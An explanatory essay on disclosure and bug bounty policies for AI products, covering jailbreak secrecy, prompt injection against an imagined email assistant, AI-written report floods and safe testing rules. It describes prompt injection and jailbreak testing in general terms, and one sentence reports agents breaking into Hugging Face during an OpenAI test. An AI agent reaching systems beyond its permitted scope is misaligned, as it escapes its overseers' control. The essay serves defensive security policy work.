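OpenAI aims to authorize public disclosure within 90 days, but a researcher who has heard nothing by then still has no authorization to publish. Safe harbor depends partly on keeping the finding confidential.

Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But a researcher may not tell anyone outside the company that the flaw exists until Anthropic confirms in writing. Because there is no deadline for this confirmation, Anthropic could delay publication indefinitely by not replying, although it promises its best efforts to finish investigations promptly.

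Google gives researchers the most freedom. It pays a reward only if they give it time to fix the flaw, but it doesn't try to control which issues they disclose or how. Brown and Jaycox summed this up as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google's staff also comment on drafts that researchers choose to share, which can catch mistakes before publication.

Researchers who need to publish by a certain date, for a conference or a thesis, should ask about timing before they start testing and repeat the date in the report.

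### Should jailbreaks stay secret?

Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak program may tell others that it exists and that they take part. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak (even a resolved one), the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models or the names of other participants. These restrictions are close to the blanket secrecy that the July 2026 government guide advises against. Anthropic may use, share and publish the data participants submit indefinitely.

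There are good reasons for some secrecy. A published exploit for a faulty permission check usually stops working once the company repairs the check, but an attacker could study a blocked jailbreak and adapt it. The possible harm is also unusually large in a program about biological weapons. And if the test questions became public, people could tailor prompts to those questions without finding a method that works on others.

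Secrecy also has drawbacks. The agreement binds only the people who signed it, while others post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, as Longpre and colleagues note. Other developers may have the same weakness and never hear about it. Customers and regulators can't find out how often a safeguard failed or how long the repair took unless the company tells them. Researchers can't build on a result they haven't seen, so several may spend weeks rediscovering the same method.

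Publishing the working prompt and the model's answers is much more dangerous than reporting that somebody defeated the filters in March, that the method worked on every test question, and that the company blocked it in May. An agreement could keep the prompt secret and still let the researcher publish those facts after a fix. A ban on discussing any resolved jailbreak therefore seems broader than the security argument requires. Participants can ask for permission to publish a summary, and the best time to ask is probably when they report the jailbreak.

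### Transluce's policy

Transluce is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 27, 2026), when it publishes a finding depends on the kind of flaw. Transluce wants to warn developers first when that is likely to reduce harm, but also to stay free to publish and to keep pressure on them to fix problems.

The policy defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that meets three conditions:

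- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and would gain meaningful help from it.
- A specific technical fix exists, and the developer could feasibly apply it.

For ordinary security flaws and a small number of severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developer, unless both agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw.

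Universal jailbreaks don't fit the third condition very well, since a company may have no complete fix. Perhaps Transluce would count a filter that blocks the known method as a fix, even if variations still work.

Most problems with a model's behavior belong to a separate category, behavioral flaws, which includes flattery, deception, manipulation, hate speech, the sexual grooming of minors and poor handling of mental health. Transluce decides case by case whether to publish these flaws and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it during the notice period, and whether keeping the flaw private would make the public safer.

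If a chatbot encourages delusions in people who are already unwell, publishing the finding gives attackers little, while a worried family could switch products the same day. If nobody knows how to correct the behavior, waiting 60 days to publish would leave users at risk without speeding up a fix. For a prompt injection that steals files, early publication mainly helps attackers, and the developer may be able to block the attack within weeks.

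Even for behavioral flaws, giving the developer a few days' notice has some merit, because the developer could point out a mistake in the test or prepare help for users. Judging each case separately also makes Transluce less predictable. Developers might fairly object to this, just as researchers object when a company alone decides who acted in good faith.

#### Exceptions

Transluce lists five situations in which it may depart from its usual practice:

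- It may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make a biological weapon. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.
- It may keep some attack prompts private so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the whole problem or only blocked the published examples.
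- It may give no advance notice to developers that offer no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor, or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers.
- It may have signed a non-disclosure agreement to get special access, in which case it will try to follow the spirit of the policy.
- It may redact sensitive personal information.

The exception for signed agreements could matter most in practice, because an evaluator with special access may find the most serious flaws, and a contract is most likely to cover those flaws.

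An individual bounty hunter can't simply adopt Transluce's 60 days, because the publication terms of the program they report to still apply.

#### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce mentions no deadline in its description of the requirement, so it probably chose the 60 days itself.

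The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, issued AEF-1 on December 4, 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Transluce therefore follows a standard issued by a group it leads, which is a weaker check than a standard from another group.

Independence affects disclosure because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften or delay bad news. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this pressure and that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A published 60-day limit helps a little, but outsiders can notice a missed deadline only if they know there was something to publish.

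*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators inside AI companies to keep full editorial control and be open about their findings, methods and access. It also opposes any payment that depends on what the evaluator finds. Bug bounties do pay according to findings, but a bounty hunter earns nothing for finding no flaws, so the incentive is to exaggerate flaws rather than hide them. A company can check for exaggeration by trying to reproduce the flaw.

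### When one flaw affects several companies

A prompt that defeats one company's model may also work on others, because developers train their models in similar ways. Longpre and colleagues found little sign that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, so the researcher usually has to warn the other companies.

Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other organizations' services. Researchers can follow its confidentiality rule by testing the other company's product under that company's program and reporting only those results, without mentioning Anthropic.

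The jailbreak program is harder to reconcile with this because its public terms mention no exception for warning another developer. Someone who finds that a jailbreak also works on ChatGPT would need Anthropic's consent to tell OpenAI. Applicants should ask about such cases before signing.

For a flaw that seems to affect several companies, a reasonable order is:

1. Work out where the fault lies. If it is in a shared piece of software, tell the people who maintain it first.
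2. Tell the first company that others may be affected, and ask whether you may share the details with them.
3. Test another company's product only if its rules allow the test, and from your own accounts there.
4. Send each company its own report, with the model, version and success rate for its product.
5. Ask everyone to agree on one publication date.

Google's early-2025 open-source rules required researchers who found a flaw in another project's code to report it to that project and wait until 30 days after the fix before giving Google the details. Google reasoned that outside developers, like Google, deserve to hear first about flaws in their own code.

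The common date matters because the first publication alerts attackers to the flaw in everyone else's products. A researcher can probably arrange the date by email with two or three companies, but a coordinator such as CERT/CC makes sense when there are ten, or when nobody knows which products have the flaw. The FLARE-AI form can also help by suggesting recipients for a report. The reporter chooses who gets it, and the system doesn't store a central copy, which would be an obvious target for attackers.

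*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposed a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center to handle shared flaws. Stanford HAI describes the center as a kind of public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to address them. A public list would let a small developer learn from a flaw in a larger company's model, but the center would have to keep unfixed flaws off the list until the affected developers had time to act.

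### When a company doesn't answer

A company that doesn't reply to a report may still be fixing the problem, or its bounty team may have too many reports to read. DeepSeek closed its open database without replying to Wiz.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. If no acknowledgment arrives by then, the researcher should first check that the report went to the right program and that no message is waiting on the platform. They can then send a short follow-up that gives the date of the original report and the impact in its first line, and later try another official contact, such as the one for questions about the policy. Asking on social media whether anyone knows someone at the company may also work, as long as the post doesn't hint at the flaw.

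If the company still doesn't answer, a coordinator can approach it on the researcher's behalf. Researchers in Anthropic's program should ask Anthropic before contacting one, because a coordinator is also a third party. When somebody is in immediate danger and Anthropic won't reply, following its rule may conflict with the public interest, and the researcher should get legal advice before breaking it.

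OpenAI and Anthropic both deny safe harbor to people who use threats, so a researcher who follows up with "pay me or I publish" would lose that protection. Writing "I hope to publish on March 1; please tell me if you need more time" is much safer, though the researcher would still need the permission those programs require. Transluce's time limit applies to every company, so it looks less like a threat against one.

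Some companies have no bug bounty program, so the researcher can choose when to publish but has no safe harbor. It is usually enough to publish what users need to protect themselves, such as advice to disconnect their mailbox from the assistant, without including the prompt used to steal their mail.

### The flood of AI-written reports

In 2026, many programs received far more reports than their staff could handle. Language models can write a convincing report of a flaw in seconds, and staff may need hours to discover that the flaw doesn't exist.

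The project behind the data-transfer tool curl suspended its paid bounty in January. Curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, blamed an "explosion in AI slop reports", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Submissions to Bugcrowd, the platform OpenAI uses, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings. The software company Nextcloud paused its program in April. MakePlans, a smaller company, ended its program partly because people who sent poor reports often ignored its follow-up questions, according to its *Bug bounty* notice.

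AI also finds real flaws faster than people can fix them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for flaws in open-source software, paused payouts in April. HackerOne said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted", according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Requiring better proof filters out false reports but doesn't reduce the backlog of real flaws.

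#### Google's freeze

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes Google's notice, in which the company blamed a "significant rise in automated submissions" and described the "vast majority" as invalid. Google plans to rework this part of the program and give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

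The freeze is narrower than headlines such as *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) suggest. Google still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, which affect how its software is built and distributed, and its Cloud program may accept some of the other reports. Google's bounty for AI products is a separate program.

Google had tried stricter rules first. In March it began requiring stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain less serious flaws. Some of the AI-written reports it had received contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Others described real coding mistakes, but in code that an attacker could never reach or where the mistake made little difference to security. Google closed the channel seven months later anyway, so the stricter rules evidently hadn't reduced the volume enough.

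Google's own AI agent, PageBreak, found more than 500 flaws of one common type in Google's web apps. Google can require its agents to prove a flaw before an engineer sees it, but it can't stop outsiders from submitting reports without proof.

#### GitHub's two programs

GitHub kept its public bounty program and added a permanent, invitation-only VIP program. GitHub (2026) announced in July that VIP researchers would get higher rewards, faster replies and closer contact with its engineers. To qualify, a researcher must have reported one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity flaws. GitHub lowered rewards in the public program, and the new terms apply to reports made from July 27.

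The public program now also requires a minimum Signal, a HackerOne score based on the quality of a researcher's past reports. People who don't meet it can send up to four initial reports while they build a record.

#### Using AI to write a report

Neither GitHub nor Anthropic bans AI assistance. GitHub explicitly welcomes it if the researcher has verified and reproduced the finding. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and threatens to close AI-written reports only if they are false or theoretical. It also requires researchers to confirm that they are the rightful authors of the underlying work. Anyone submitting findings from an agent that ran unattended may want to check whether they meet this requirement.

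Before submitting a report that an AI system helped to write, the researcher should run every step by hand in a new session, check that the files and functions named in the report exist, and confirm an attacker could reach the faulty code. They should then cut anything staff don't need in order to repeat the test.

### What this means for newcomers

Four attempts are plenty for someone with one solid finding, and GitHub says it doesn't want to shut out new researchers. But beginners usually learn partly by making mistakes. If each of a newcomer's four reports had a one-in-six chance of leading to a change, as in the first year of Google's AI bounty, the chance that none would is 48%. The comparison is rough, because a valid report doesn't always lead to a change, but a capable beginner could use up all four attempts with little success.

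A person sending machine-written guesses would do much worse. If one guess in fifty were valid, all four would fail 92% of the time. The limit therefore separates the two groups, though it works less well if the sender can keep opening new accounts.

A rejected report also hurts a researcher more than it used to. GitHub warns that reporting a finding on its ineligible list may lower the researcher's Signal, which can then limit how many reports they may send. This discourages researchers from reporting when a model prints what might be a stranger's details, even though they should. If the details turn out to be invented, a newcomer will have used one of four chances on them. Companies could avoid this by not counting honest reports of possible data leaks against anyone. Until they do, a newcomer can ask the program's contact where to send such a report, but shouldn't delay it to protect a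 score.

The private programs favor people who already have a record in ordinary security work. A linguist or a doctor who is good at finding dangerous model behavior may have no HackerOne history, and the open-source bounties where they might have built one are closing or no longer pay. Their best first report is probably a single flaw they can reproduce between two test accounts, in a product they know well.

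## What the limits leave untested, and how programs allow deeper tests

A researcher who follows every rule will miss some flaws that a criminal could find. A criminal who wants the mail that Marlow, the imaginary assistant, can read might start with a forgotten server, a connected tool or an employee who answers the phone. If a program opens only the main app to testing, nobody from outside checks the other routes. This is why the agencies behind the July 2026 guide asked for wide scopes.

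Some flaws appear only when many real people use a service at once. Two test accounts are very unlikely to reveal them, even under a wider scope.

### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some people could see the titles of another user's chats in their own history. The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to someone else if both users were active around the same time. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's server used to fetch user data from a fast temporary store called Redis. It worked like this:

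1. The server asked for one user's data over a connection that many users' requests shared.
2. Something cancelled the request after the server had sent it but before the server had read the answer.
3. The connection went back into the shared pool with the answer still waiting.
4. The next request on that connection, from any user, picked up the leftover answer.

This usually caused an error. But sometimes the leftover data happened to match the expected type, and the server displayed it as if it belonged to the second user.

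At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused many more cancelled requests. It later found that the fault might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window. These details included names, email addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. Some subscription emails went to the wrong people. OpenAI believed that extremely few users had their data revealed to someone else.

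Suppose a fault like this gives a session the data of one of a million active users, chosen at random. A researcher has two accounts, A and B, and is signed in to A. If the fault occurs in that session, the chance that the data comes from B is about one in a million, and the researcher will almost always see a stranger's data instead. Of all the mix-ups on the service, only about one in 500 billion would involve both A and B.

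Opening more accounts barely helps. With 1,000 accounts, the researcher would still see a stranger's data in about 999 of every 1,000 mix-ups.

The researcher might also never see a mix-up. If one request in ten million went wrong, someone who sent 10,000 requests would have a 0.1% chance of seeing one, while a service that handled 100 million requests a day would produce about ten mix-ups daily. The researcher can't improve the odds by flooding the server, because the programs forbid that.

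#### Would wider permission have helped?

The 2023 fault is good evidence that own-account testing misses things, but weaker evidence that researchers need access to strangers' data. Nobody could have aimed the fault at a particular user. Rules like OpenAI's current ones would have let anyone who noticed unfamiliar chat titles report them, and would only have barred reloading the page to collect more. OpenAI didn't need more, because it could identify the affected users by searching its own logs and combining several sources.

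OpenAI also added checks that data from the store matches the user who requested it. These checks can catch a mix-up between any two users without anyone reading their data.

A researcher could even have found the fault without touching ChatGPT. Since the library is public, they could have run it on their own computer with two invented users and cancelled requests on purpose. Any mix-up would have been between those two users. The hard part would have been knowing where to look. HackerOne advises companies to give researchers an overview of an AI product's parts and the data flowing between them. An overview that named the library would have helped, but it would also help an attacker, so a company may prefer to share it only with registered researchers.

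### What else two test accounts miss

#### Access beyond the first break

Attackers can use one flaw to reach the next. In 2015, the researcher Wes Wineberg reported a problem with Instagram to its owner, Facebook, and kept looking for others while he waited for a reply. According to International Business Times' *Instagram Security Flaw*, he found keys to Instagram's Amazon Web Services storage in server configuration files and used them to look at 82 storage units.

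Sophos (2015) listed what Wineberg said he could reach, including source code, the keys that sign login cookies, the keys for Instagram's phone apps, and employee passwords, some of them "extremely weak". The award was $2,500. If he had stopped at the first flaw, his report would not have shown how much else an intruder could reach, which was the most alarming discovery.

Facebook's chief security officer, Alex Stamos, called the work unethical. SC Media quoted his argument that intentionally taking data is "not useful in understanding and addressing the core issue". That is convincing for users' pictures, which engineers don't need to replace a stolen key. Facebook did need to know which keys were exposed before it could replace them, which weakens his argument, but its staff could have traced the keys themselves once they knew about the configuration files. Wineberg therefore didn't need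 to copy anything to make the point.

AI agents make such chains more important. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, which describes the company's automated security work, warns that agents can now keep what they learn from one session to the next, connect separate weaknesses, and carry out complex attacks that used to be impractical. A flaw that looks minor on its own may therefore be more dangerous than it was a few years ago.

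#### Long histories

A test account is much smaller and simpler than a real one. Someone who has used Marlow for three years might have 40,000 emails, hundreds of saved memories and four contacts called Anna, and Marlow has to choose which of these to read for each task. A hostile email might work only because it resembles an old thread, or fail because Marlow never reads it. A tester using a mailbox with twelve invented messages would see neither effect.

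Meta partly solves this by letting researchers who can't reproduce a flaw on a test account use a real account they are authorized to use, except for automated testing. They may also use another person's account with the owner's explicit written consent, which OpenAI's rule doesn't allow. A real account has a real history to test with, but it also contains other people's messages.

#### Deception of staff

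Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic exclude social engineering from their programs, so they can't learn from bounty reports whether their support staff would reset a password for a convincing stranger. An attacker who managed this wouldn't need a prompt injection. The exclusion still makes sense for a program open to everyone, because employees can't tell a tester from a criminal and haven't agreed to take part.

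### The case for keeping the limits

Users never agreed to let strangers read their chats to test a server, and the company can't consent for them. The harm would also add up across researchers. If each researcher Google paid in 2025 had opened ten users' records to strengthen a report, they would have read more than 7,000 records in total.

A company also can't check what happens to the data after a test. Its logs may show which records the server sent, but not whether the researcher photographed the screen or backed up the files to a laptop that was later stolen. The company has to trust the researcher's promise to delete everything. If the researcher used only invented data, it doesn't matter whether they kept a copy.

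Thieves could also use broad permission as an excuse. If researchers may open as many records as they consider necessary, a thief caught with 10,000 can claim to have needed them all. Stamos raised this concern with the head of Synack, a security company that employed Wineberg on contract. According to Engadget's *Facebook accuses bug hunter of unethical behavior* (2015), Stamos said Facebook couldn't let Wineberg "set a precedent that anybody can exfiltrate unnecessary amounts of data" and call it research.

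This argument applies only to thieves who get caught, and many never have to explain themselves. It is still a good reason to write precise rules. Wineberg believed that Facebook's terms didn't specifically exclude what he had done. A rule saying where to stop would have warned him and given Facebook something more specific to cite than a general complaint about ethics.

The case for letting researchers look in more places and use more methods is strong, but the case for letting them read other people's data is much weaker. A company can investigate most of the gaps described here without showing private data to strangers. The main exception is research into how much personal information a model has memorized, because the findings themselves consist of personal information.

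### Why rewards tempt researchers to go further

Even a researcher who knows where to stop may have a financial reason to continue. OpenAI raised its security bounties in early November 2026. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) had already announced the $100,000 maximum base award. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints of the award ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, and new bonuses bring the maximum total to $172,000.

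High-quality reports also earn a multiplier on the base award. OpenAI says a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers by isolating the bug, showing when someone can exploit it and demonstrating its impact. But its rules tell researchers to stop as soon as a flaw exposes other people's data.

A researcher can meet both of these demands when a flaw lets one user reach another's data, because retrieving a marker from their own second account demonstrates the full effect. The demands conflict when the impact depends on what the flaw gives access to, as with an exposed key.

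Suppose a researcher has a critical finding worth $30,000 and sees a 10% chance that going further would turn it into an exceptional one worth $100,000. If the company pays only for what the report demonstrates, continuing is worth an extra $7,000 on average. Financially, continuing makes sense unless the chance of losing the whole award for breaking the rules is above about 19%. The researcher would also be risking their legal protection, which is worth more than $7,000 to most people, but someone excited by a discovery may not consider that.

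Staff who review reports can add to the temptation to exceed the limits. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked keys and passwords, reported that reviewers responded to all its reports by asking it to demonstrate exploitation. GitGuardian thinks it is ethical to check whether a key works, which systems it opens and what privileges it gives, but not to read production data. Microsoft's rules would prohibit even trying the key. A researcher who is asked to demonstrate exploitation should ask for written permission that names the key and the commands they may run.

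#### Paying for what the company's own staff find

A company can reduce the temptation by working out the worst realistic result itself and paying for that. Meta says it bases rewards on both the reported bug and its own research into where the bug could lead, using the "maximum security impact found internally". Meta (2022) gives an example from Hermes, its open-source JavaScript engine. In August 2020, an outside researcher reported that a sorting function could read memory outside its permitted area, though an attacker couldn't see what it had read. Meta's engineers investigated further and eventually used the flaw to run the video game Doom.

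According to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*, a panel considers the most dangerous attack it can think of and raises the award if the reporter missed that attack. When the panel is unsure about the impact, it pays the higher amount.

Under a policy like this, the researcher with the $30,000 finding could stop and still have the same 10% chance of receiving $100,000, without risking disqualification. But Google usually gives a lower rating to a problem that an attacker can exploit only in combination with other, undiscovered flaws, so someone who has found the first part of a chain still has a reason to look for the second.

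Researchers also have to trust that staff will investigate as thoroughly as they would. Large awards for modest first reports may help build that trust. In January 2026, Rony K Roy reported a flaw of limited severity that exposed Meta's customer support data. Further investigation showed that it affected several support channels, and Meta paid him $78,000, according to Paubox. Companies could also build trust by publishing how often their staff raise an award after their own investigation.

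### Five ways to allow deeper tests

| Method | What it can reveal | Whose data it puts at risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the service with invented data | Chains of flaws, destructive actions, effects of heavy traffic | No customer's, if the copy is fully separate | Running and updating a second system |
| Company-owned victim accounts in the live service | Flaws that let a tester reach a chosen account | Strangers', if the tester misses the target | Staff time to create and monitor the accounts |
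| Permission to continue after a first report | What lies behind the first flaw | Depends on what the permission allows | Quick decisions, and perhaps a delayed fix |
| Vetted testers under contract | Weaknesses in staff procedures and internal networks | Users' and employees' | Fees, and fewer people looking |
| An internal security sprint with outside researchers | Flaws in private code and internal systems | Anyone's whose data those systems hold | Many employees' time |

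#### A copy with invented data

HackerOne recommends a test environment as close to the live service as possible, filled with dummy data that the company can reset. Braze, which makes customer messaging software, launched a bounty program that invites outsiders to attack a version of its platform that contains no customer data. In such a copy, researchers can delete files, follow an attack chain to its end, look at every record and cause random mix-ups without exposing customer data.

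A copy may still behave differently from the live service. In a separate incident on March 15, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new Redis cluster whose connection limit was set wrongly. The company missed the mistake on its staging copy, in a canary release (a trial on a small part of the live system) and while writing data to both clusters, because none of these had enough connections to reach the limit. The mistake caused an outage, not a leak, but a leak that depends on heavy traffic could be missed in the same way.

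Copying an AI product for testing raises two further problems. A full-size copy needs a lot of expensive computing power, but a smaller one is less likely to reveal faults caused by heavy traffic. The copy also contains the same model as the live service, which may have memorized real people's details, so the data rule still has to apply to the model's answers even if every account is fake.

#### Company-owned victim accounts

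A company can instead create fake customers in the live service and tell researchers which ones to attack. Datadog's *Platform Safety* tells researchers who want to test access to another customer's data to create another test account or ask Datadog for help, and not to try customers at random.

Security teams already use similar accounts as alarms. *Canary User Accounts* (Moore, 2026) describes accounts filled with fake data that no legitimate person uses, so any access to them is a sign of a break-in. A company could set up a similar victim account for researchers, plant a secret marker in it, and publish only the account's identifier. A researcher could then prove the flaw by sending back the marker, so the company wouldn't have to rely on the researcher's word.

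Markers can also show how deep a researcher got. Apple builds "Target Flags" into its operating systems for this purpose. Each flag corresponds to a reward amount and confirms what the researcher gained, such as the ability to read and write memory or to run code. An online service could put one marker in a chat, another in the administrator's console and a third in a file on the server. Someone who reached the server could then prove it with the third marker, without opening any customer's files. If the McHire hiring site had included a fake application for testing, the researchers who examined the site could have proved the flaw they found without opening a real person's application.

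Testing against fake accounts works only when the tester can choose which account to target. Suppose a company plants 10,000 fake accounts among a million users, and a fault shows the tester data from random accounts. The tester would see 99 strangers' data on average before reaching a fake account. The tester also needs the exact identifiers of the fake accounts, because changing one digit may open a real account.

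Companies could extend the idea to training data by adding records of invented people before they train a model. Researchers could then try to extract those records. The company would have to plan this well before release, and the result would measure only how well the model memorized that kind of record.

#### Permission to continue

Under Apple's rules, researchers get extra time to build a complex chain of exploits after they demonstrate the security impact of one part. Meta tells researchers to submit a question before taking any action that the program's terms don't clearly cover.

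For an online service, the permission should name the systems, the actions and an end date. In the Instagram case, Facebook could have let Wineberg list the storage units he could reach with the keys, but not open any files in them. He might then have shown how far his access extended without copying the stored data. The company has to give permission before the test because, under the *Sullivan* ruling, it can't authorize access afterwards.

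A company wants to fix the first flaw quickly, but the researcher may need it open to continue testing. Leaving a serious flaw open on a live service is hard to justify, because criminals may find it too. A better arrangement is to fix it and give the researcher an account with the same access the flaw provided, preferably in a test copy of the service. This takes staff time that many programs don't have, so a company might offer it only for serious findings or to researchers with a good record.

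#### Vetted testers under contract

Some tests are too risky for an open program but reasonable for a few people the company has vetted. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that OpenAI hired the security firm SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production environments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI announced that another firm, Hacktron, would test whether its systems are secure when they connect to outside services. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly select the participants in their private jailbreak campaigns, which test for dangerous model output.

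A contract can require testers to work on company computers, record their sessions and accept inspections afterwards. This largely answers the objection that nobody can check what a tester copied. A contract can also allow testers to deceive employees, provided that a few managers know about the test and can stop it.

Users still haven't consented, so the testers should use planted accounts wherever they can. Selecting testers also has a drawback, because a small firm brings fewer perspectives than thousands of strangers.

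#### OpenAI's planned security sprint

In November 2026, OpenAI announced an internal security sprint with the security firm Cathedral, to search intensively for flaws in OpenAI's own systems. Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, says the work will also include testing fixes.

In a recent sprint, OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to find, confirm and fix flaws across the company, and treated the work as urgently as a response to a real attack. Few companies could copy this, since one week of full-time work by 250 people equals about five years of work by one person. But a sprint can cover source code and internal tools that bounty hunters aren't allowed to touch.

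Outsiders have a harder time judging the results. OpenAI published a chart of serious findings that staff had marked as completed or resolved, but cautioned that these labels don't prove anyone had deployed and independently verified the fixes. Using models to attack internal systems is also risky. During an OpenAI test, agents broke into Hugging Face.

A smaller company would do better to start with planted accounts and a promise to pay researchers for the impact its own staff find. Neither requires a second copy of the service, and both make it easier for researchers to stop early. The company can add a test copy or a contract when it needs to investigate something specific, such as behavior under heavy traffic or its staff's response to deception.

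### A checklist for drafting the three rules

Marlow has memory and access to email, so it raises most of the questions a company has to settle. The company should test its draft rules on a few awkward cases before publishing them. For example, if a researcher opens Marlow and sees three unfamiliar chat titles, the rules should specify that the researcher should not reload the page, what to write down and whom to tell. The wording below is a starting point for the company's lawyers, and the numbers are examples that the company should adjust to its own systems.

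| Question to settle | Marlow's draft rule |
|---|---|
| **Own accounts** | |
| Where do researchers get a victim? | "Open up to five accounts with your program email address. On request, we will lend you a victim account with 20,000 invented emails and three years of invented memories." |
| May they use a friend's account? | "No, even if your friend agrees. Ask us for another test account." |
| May they attack their everyday account? | "No, because your mailbox contains other people's messages. Do report anything strange you notice there." |
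| Where may a hijacked assistant send data? | "Only to mailboxes and servers you control. Leave the victim's address book empty." |
| **Other people's data** | |
| When must they stop? | "Stop at the first item that neither you nor we created for testing." |
| What may they keep? | "Keep the time, your request and the names of the exposed fields. Send your report immediately, then delete the content. Leave the chat in your account until we reply." |
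| What if a model may have invented the details? | "Report them without checking whether they are real. An honest mistake will not count against you." |
| How can they get permission to go further? | "Ask in your report and wait. We will answer within two business days and name the systems, actions and end date." |
| Does going further increase the reward? | "No. We will investigate the worst realistic result ourselves and pay for that." |
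| **Scope** | |
| Which systems may they test? | "Test Marlow's app, API, memory store and email connector at the addresses listed here. Do not test the email provider's servers." |
| How much traffic may they send? | "Send up to 30 requests a minute and run up to 200 injection trials a day. Ask us for the test copy if you need more." |
| Which tests are unpaid, and which are forbidden? | "We do not pay for ordinary jailbreaks, but you may try them on your own accounts. Never overload the service or deceive our staff." |
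| Who is responsible for an AI agent? | "You are responsible for every request your agent sends. Restrict its network access to the systems listed here." |
| **Beyond the rules** | |
| Does the company authorize the work? | "We authorize testing that follows these rules, and we will not take legal action over it or over accidental violations made in good faith." |
| Who covers what the rules leave out? | An internal list with a named owner for each gap: an automatic check that every response belongs to the user who asked, a load test on the copy before each major release, and a yearly contract to test how staff respond to deception. |
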